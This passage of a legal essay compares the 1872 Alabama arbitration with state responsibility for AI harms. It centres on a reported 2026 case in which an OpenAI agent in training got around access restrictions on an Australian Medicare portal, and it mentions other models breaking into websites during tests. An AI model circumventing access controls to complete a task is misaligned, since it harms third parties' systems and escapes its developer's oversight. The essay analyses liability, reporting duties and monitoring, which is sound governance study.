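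It is less clear who should pay for harm done by copies of a model. The Geneva tribunal held that liability for tenders followed liability for their parent ships, and a claimant might argue the same for copies. But the Alabama and the Florida supplied their tenders with men, weapons and orders. That reasoning covers copies the developer runs itself, as when one company operates hundreds of agents, but not a published model that a stranger downloads, retrains and uses for a crime. In that case, the claimant would do better to argue that allowing publication was itself careless.

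Unlike a raider's captain, who intended the harm he did, an AI model may do something that nobody planned. State responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, so an agent's unexpected act may leave nobody internationally responsible, according to Just Security's article. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that AI companies make a similar point about their own liability, saying that unpredictable and openly published models make it harder to assign responsibility. In cyberspace, a claimant must also prove that the state knew its territory was being used to cause harm, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the territorial tort exception in the age of proxy states*.

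The defence that an incident was unforeseeable weakens each time it is used. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove foreseeability now that such incidents had begun. OpenAI had not anticipated the Hugging Face attack. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into three websites during tests. Calo's point about lawsuits against companies also applies to governments. When Adams warned Russell about the Alabama, the Oreto had already left Liverpool under a false story, so the British government knew how such a ship might escape, even though it could not have predicted the Alabama's route.

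Unpredictable behaviour also makes the period after release more important. The arbitrators blamed Britain for failing to act against the Alabama when she entered colonial ports, long after it had let her leave Liverpool. A government that could not have foreseen a model's conduct might still be at fault if it learned of that conduct and left the model running. The government can act faster than a colonial governor could, if the developer still controls the model.

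### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues proposed that governments create an International AI Organization to judge how well each country regulates its developers. The organisation would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. The system would work in this order:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's rules and regulators meet the standards, and certifies those that do.
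3. National regulators supervise the companies.
4. Participating countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

The organisation could require countries to write these trade restrictions into their own law before certifying them. Enforcement between states usually fails because each government waits for the others to act. Trager and colleagues argue that, under this requirement, governments would instead have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

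Trager and colleagues preferred national regulators to international inspectors, partly because countries with leading developers would not want foreigners to see their companies' secrets. A local regulator can also respond faster to a violation. A country without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies as a service. A small group of countries could start and others could join later. Trager and colleagues left out military AI because they expected agreement on it to be slower.

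The Geneva award supports the choice to judge governments. It shows that arbitrators can examine a country's laws, its officials' knowledge and the speed of their response without putting the manufacturer on trial. It also gives the organisation a reason to reject a government's argument that its own law prevents it from acting. However, the tribunal had no means of acting before the loss. It decided ten years after the Alabama sailed, whereas a certifier could withdraw approval as soon as a regulator stopped doing its job.

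The Alabama's history also shows why a useful certifier would have to examine individual cases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows what a certifier's criteria might look like. It assesses whether laws set out the duties of developers, service providers, users and regulators, and whether anyone holds them to those duties. Its top grade for emergencies requires plans, a practical response, review, and arrangements for coordination or recovery. In 1862 Britain had a statute, customs officers in every port and a procedure for taking legal advice. It might have passed a check of those alone, since the failure was in how officials handled one case over five weeks. Article VII of the treaty made the arbitrators examine Britain's conduct ship by ship.

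Trade restrictions may also work badly against the countries that lead AI development. Llerena wrote in 2023 that the United States and its allies dominated the development of general AI and the design and manufacture of the chips it needs. Other countries could threaten to stop buying from the United States, but carrying out the threat would mean losing its models. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed this dependence when a decision in Washington cut off users in Australia and everywhere else. Restrictions are more likely to work against a small country that tries to attract careless developers. Against the leading country, an injured state would have to rely on the pressures that moved Britain, such as fear of retaliation or the wish for a rule that would bind its rivals.

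Governments have not created the organisation, but later proposals kept much of its design. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested national rules based on computing power, including risk assessments, advance approvals and reports on the use of data centres. An international agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* found strong benefits from internationalising model evaluations, incident monitoring and oversight of companies that provide computing power. It found smaller or mixed benefits for chip distribution, which casts some doubt on withholding chips as a sanction.

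ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, would make the binding part narrower. Its model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. Its binding rules would cover loss of control over frontier systems and the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and only above a threshold of computing power and capability. The Washington rules took a similar approach, requiring a government to stop certain ships but leaving the rest of the arms trade alone. A short list is easier for governments to accept and makes clear what they must prevent.

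### Regulating the companies directly

Chesterman wanted an international agency for the most dangerous uses of AI, such as systems that nobody can contain, and industry standards for ordinary risks. He modelled the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency but expected states to remain the main enforcers. He recalled that in 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada had proposed an international body with exclusive control over atomic power, from raw materials to power plants. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. For an agency to license AI companies itself, states would have to give up similar control, and the agency would have to see the secrets that Trager and colleagues wanted to protect.

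Supporters of direct regulation can point to a gap in the award, which British taxpayers paid while Laird Brothers kept their earnings. Llerena proposed a global regime that would also hold the major actors in high-risk AI accountable through oversight, complaints and enforcement.

National law could hold the companies liable without a new agency. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The institute argues that the law has always treated this kind of risk as abnormally dangerous. Liability under existing law is less certain. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent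 very differently. Calo doubted that a criminal case would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness.

Strict liability would have changed the incentives on the Mersey, because Lairds could not have defended themselves by saying they had not known what their customer planned. But the Crown would still have had to win its cases in British courts, and it had lost the Alexandra's case at trial and failed in every later attempt to reverse the verdict. Foreign victims today face a further obstacle, since they may have to sue in a distant country under its law. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim did not proceed, but it raised questions about which country's courts would hear it and whose law would apply.

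A company may also be unable to pay. The Future of Life Institute says that one failure could cause more damage than any victim, user or insurer could absorb, and a developer's own assets may not cover it. Tran points to nuclear energy, where private insurance covers part of the cost of an accident and the state often has to cover losses above the insurers' limit. Under a similar scheme for AI, the developer would pay up to a limit and its home state would pay the rest. This would correct the main injustice of 1872 without making victims depend on one company's solvency. Tran does not propose such a scheme, because rivalry between countries makes a binding agreement unlikely. Britain paid in 1873 because it had consented to arbitration, and a state that hosts an AI developer would also have to consent.

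## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system, 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training got into an Australian government website and opened non-public files. OpenAI is an American company, so Australia could ask, as the Geneva arbitrators asked of Britain, what American officials had been warned of, what they could lawfully have done, and what they did afterwards. The answers are conditional, because the United States has not accepted anything like the three rules for AI.

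### From the intrusion to the notice

OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which repeated much of the company's later statement. The model was experimental and for internal use only, and OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at a health research agency. It then got around the restrictions on a portal where researchers look up statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts this between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, still 18 June in the United States.

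Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* raised the possibility that the agent had not broken in and had only read published information. OpenAI largely settled the question in its own statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), by conceding that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. Its accounts of what the agent took do not quite match. In its first email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. In the statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Both times it said it had found no access to patient records.

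OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. They emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address where members of the public report security flaws. The company had taken fifty-four days to notice the intrusion and another twenty-nine to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said that the response "was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He explained that staff had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

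The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia opened the email a day and a half after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the notice, according to documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

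### Australia's response

Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. These steps concerned the company or Australia's own systems, and none was a claim against the United States, though Canberra may have protested to Washington in private. Press coverage treats American policy mostly as background. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) mentions earlier American criticism of Australia's social media ban for children, and Dar's *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'* (2026) reports experts' view that tougher AI laws could add to the strain.

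Article 43 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles requires a state that wants to hold another responsible to give it notice of the claim. Australia can still give notice, but it could lose its claim if it acquiesces for long enough.

Canberra had reasons to deal only with the company. The Straits Times reports that the government was keen for American AI firms to invest in Australia, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). There was also no obvious court for a claim against the United States, since it withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

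Existing Australian law also offered little basis for prosecuting OpenAI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute the company. But a lawyer, Blaine Hattie, pointed out in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent, which would be very difficult if nobody there had foreseen what the agent did. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. HeadTopics partly compiles its stories with AI, so this needs confirmation from the police's own answer to parliament.

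In November the government accepted all the recommendations of its review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* lists mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties, with a bill to follow in 2027. The review also proposed a new offence for a company whose model causes harm it took no reasonable steps to prevent (Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC). This would avoid the problem Hattie described, because prosecutors would have to prove what the company failed to do, not what the agent "knew". It would also impose on the developer a duty of care much like the one the Geneva arbitrators applied to a government.

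### What Washington had been warned of

Nobody could have warned the American government about this intrusion. OpenAI did not know of it for almost two months, and its agent had started with an ordinary question about medicines. American officials received nothing like the consul's letters or the sailors' sworn statements that reached British officials in July 1862. The United States therefore did not breach the Corfu Channel rule in June, since that rule requires knowledge, even if the agent ran on computers there.

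A wider duty of due diligence would also cover what officials should have found out. The government's directive to Anthropic showed that by mid-June it regarded some frontier models as sensitive, but the wrong people using a model is a different danger from a model breaking into a foreign website during its own training. The attack on Hugging Face in July made the second danger plain.

On these facts, the June intrusion looks more like the departures of the Georgia and the Sea King, for which the arbitrators cleared Britain, than that of the Alabama. Australia's best reply would be Adams's criticism of British ministers over the Florida, that they waited for others to bring them evidence. The International Court of Justice now expects states to seek out information about climate risks. If the same applied to AI, American officials might have had to ask developers what their internal models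 could reach on the open internet. Governments dispute whether such a duty exists for computer networks, and the general duty to prevent harm across borders covers only significant harm, which would be hard to show given Marles's description of the impact.

A later incident would suit an Australian claim better. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack the week before, within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). By then Washington had had more than two months to consider the Hugging Face attack, and Albanese, in New York, had announced the Medicare breach. How strong a claim would be depends on the harm done in New South Wales and on what American officials had asked of OpenAI since July.

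### What American officials could lawfully have done

Federal law did not require a developer to get a licence for a new model or to tell a foreign government that its agent had broken in. Kwon said OpenAI was trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions". The company had discussed an earlier episode publicly only after Reuters reported it, and then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

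Even a licensing system for releases would have missed the Medicare case, because OpenAI never intended to release the model. The harm happened during training, as if a new warship had captured a ship during its sea trials. The closest equivalent to a ship's departure was when OpenAI connected the agent to the internet.

American officials did have some powers and some voluntary arrangements:

- **Federal testing.** In 2024 OpenAI agreed to give a government institute access to its major new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, and an internal model that nobody planned to release did not clearly fall within it.
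- **Reports on safety tests.** Until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, the Biden administration's order required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models.
- **Criminal law.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and it can reach computers abroad that affect American commerce or communications. It has the same difficulty over intent as the Australian offence.
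- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, including some that injure people abroad. But it must show substantial injury to consumers, and the agent is not known to have opened anyone's records.
- **State law.** Since January 2026 California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has required large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within fifteen days of discovering it. The definition turns mostly on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably fell outside it. Had it counted, the deadline would have been about 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Canberra, and the report would have gone to Sacramento.

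If the United States owed Australia a duty of prevention, these gaps would not excuse it, because the Geneva tribunal refused to accept weak domestic law as a defence. The revoked reporting rule would be awkward for the US government, which had a way to learn about dangerous models and gave it up. The rule might not have helped, because it required companies to report test results, which might have shown that a model could break into systems but not that it was about to.

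Walsh thought prevention was simple because OpenAI could have disconnected the computer from the internet. That would have defeated the purpose of the exercise, which was to train a model to find public information. OpenAI now takes a less drastic precaution, monitoring its models in real time during tests and triggering an alarm when one misuses the internet. A government could have required this in June with little burden on anyone. A tribunal that matched the required care to the danger, as the Geneva arbitrators did, would probably ask why nobody had required it, although officials who had never seen such an incident could fairly answer that the precaution was easier to think of afterwards.

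### What Washington did afterwards

On 29 September, within a week of Albanese's announcement, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Thinkable Review reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had insisted that creators are liable for what they build, but he was talking about Hugging Face, an American company.

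Washington's equivalent of properly pursuing the Alabama would have been to make OpenAI preserve its records, to check the company's search for other victims, and to ensure that foreign governments were told promptly. OpenAI did much of this on its own. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, which goes back to November 2025, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. This work reduces the harm and would help the American defence, but a tribunal judging the state's diligence would want to know whether officials had supervised it or left it to the company.

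### What loss Australia could value

Australia's measurable losses are the cost of investigating the breach, securing the portal and running the taskforce. The Geneva arbitrators refused to award the cost of hunting the raiders, which they saw as part of the general expense of the war. The International Court of Justice took a similar line in 2018, when it decided what Nicaragua owed Costa Rica for damage to a wetland. It held that a state generally cannot recover its officials' regular salaries but may recover the cost of extra staff.

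A claim might be small. In a hypothetical case where twenty officials each spent thirty working days on the breach at A$800 a day, the total would be A$480,000. If only five of them were extra staff, Australia could recover A$120,000. By comparison, OpenAI was spending about A$717,000 a day on its own review.

Other items would be harder to recover. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected government site. Australia had reason to do that anyway, so the United States could refuse to pay for the improvement. An injured state's own negligence can also reduce its compensation, and the United States could point out that Services Australia had left a weakness in an ageing system and had not detected the intrusion. Damage to public trust in Medicare would be as hard to value in money as the indirect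 claims of 1872.

When money cannot repair an injury, the International Law Commission's articles provide for "satisfaction", which can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Kwon apologised in Sydney on the company's behalf, which did not commit the United States. The United States could express regret without conceding that it had owed Australia any duty, as Britain did over the Alabama in 1871.
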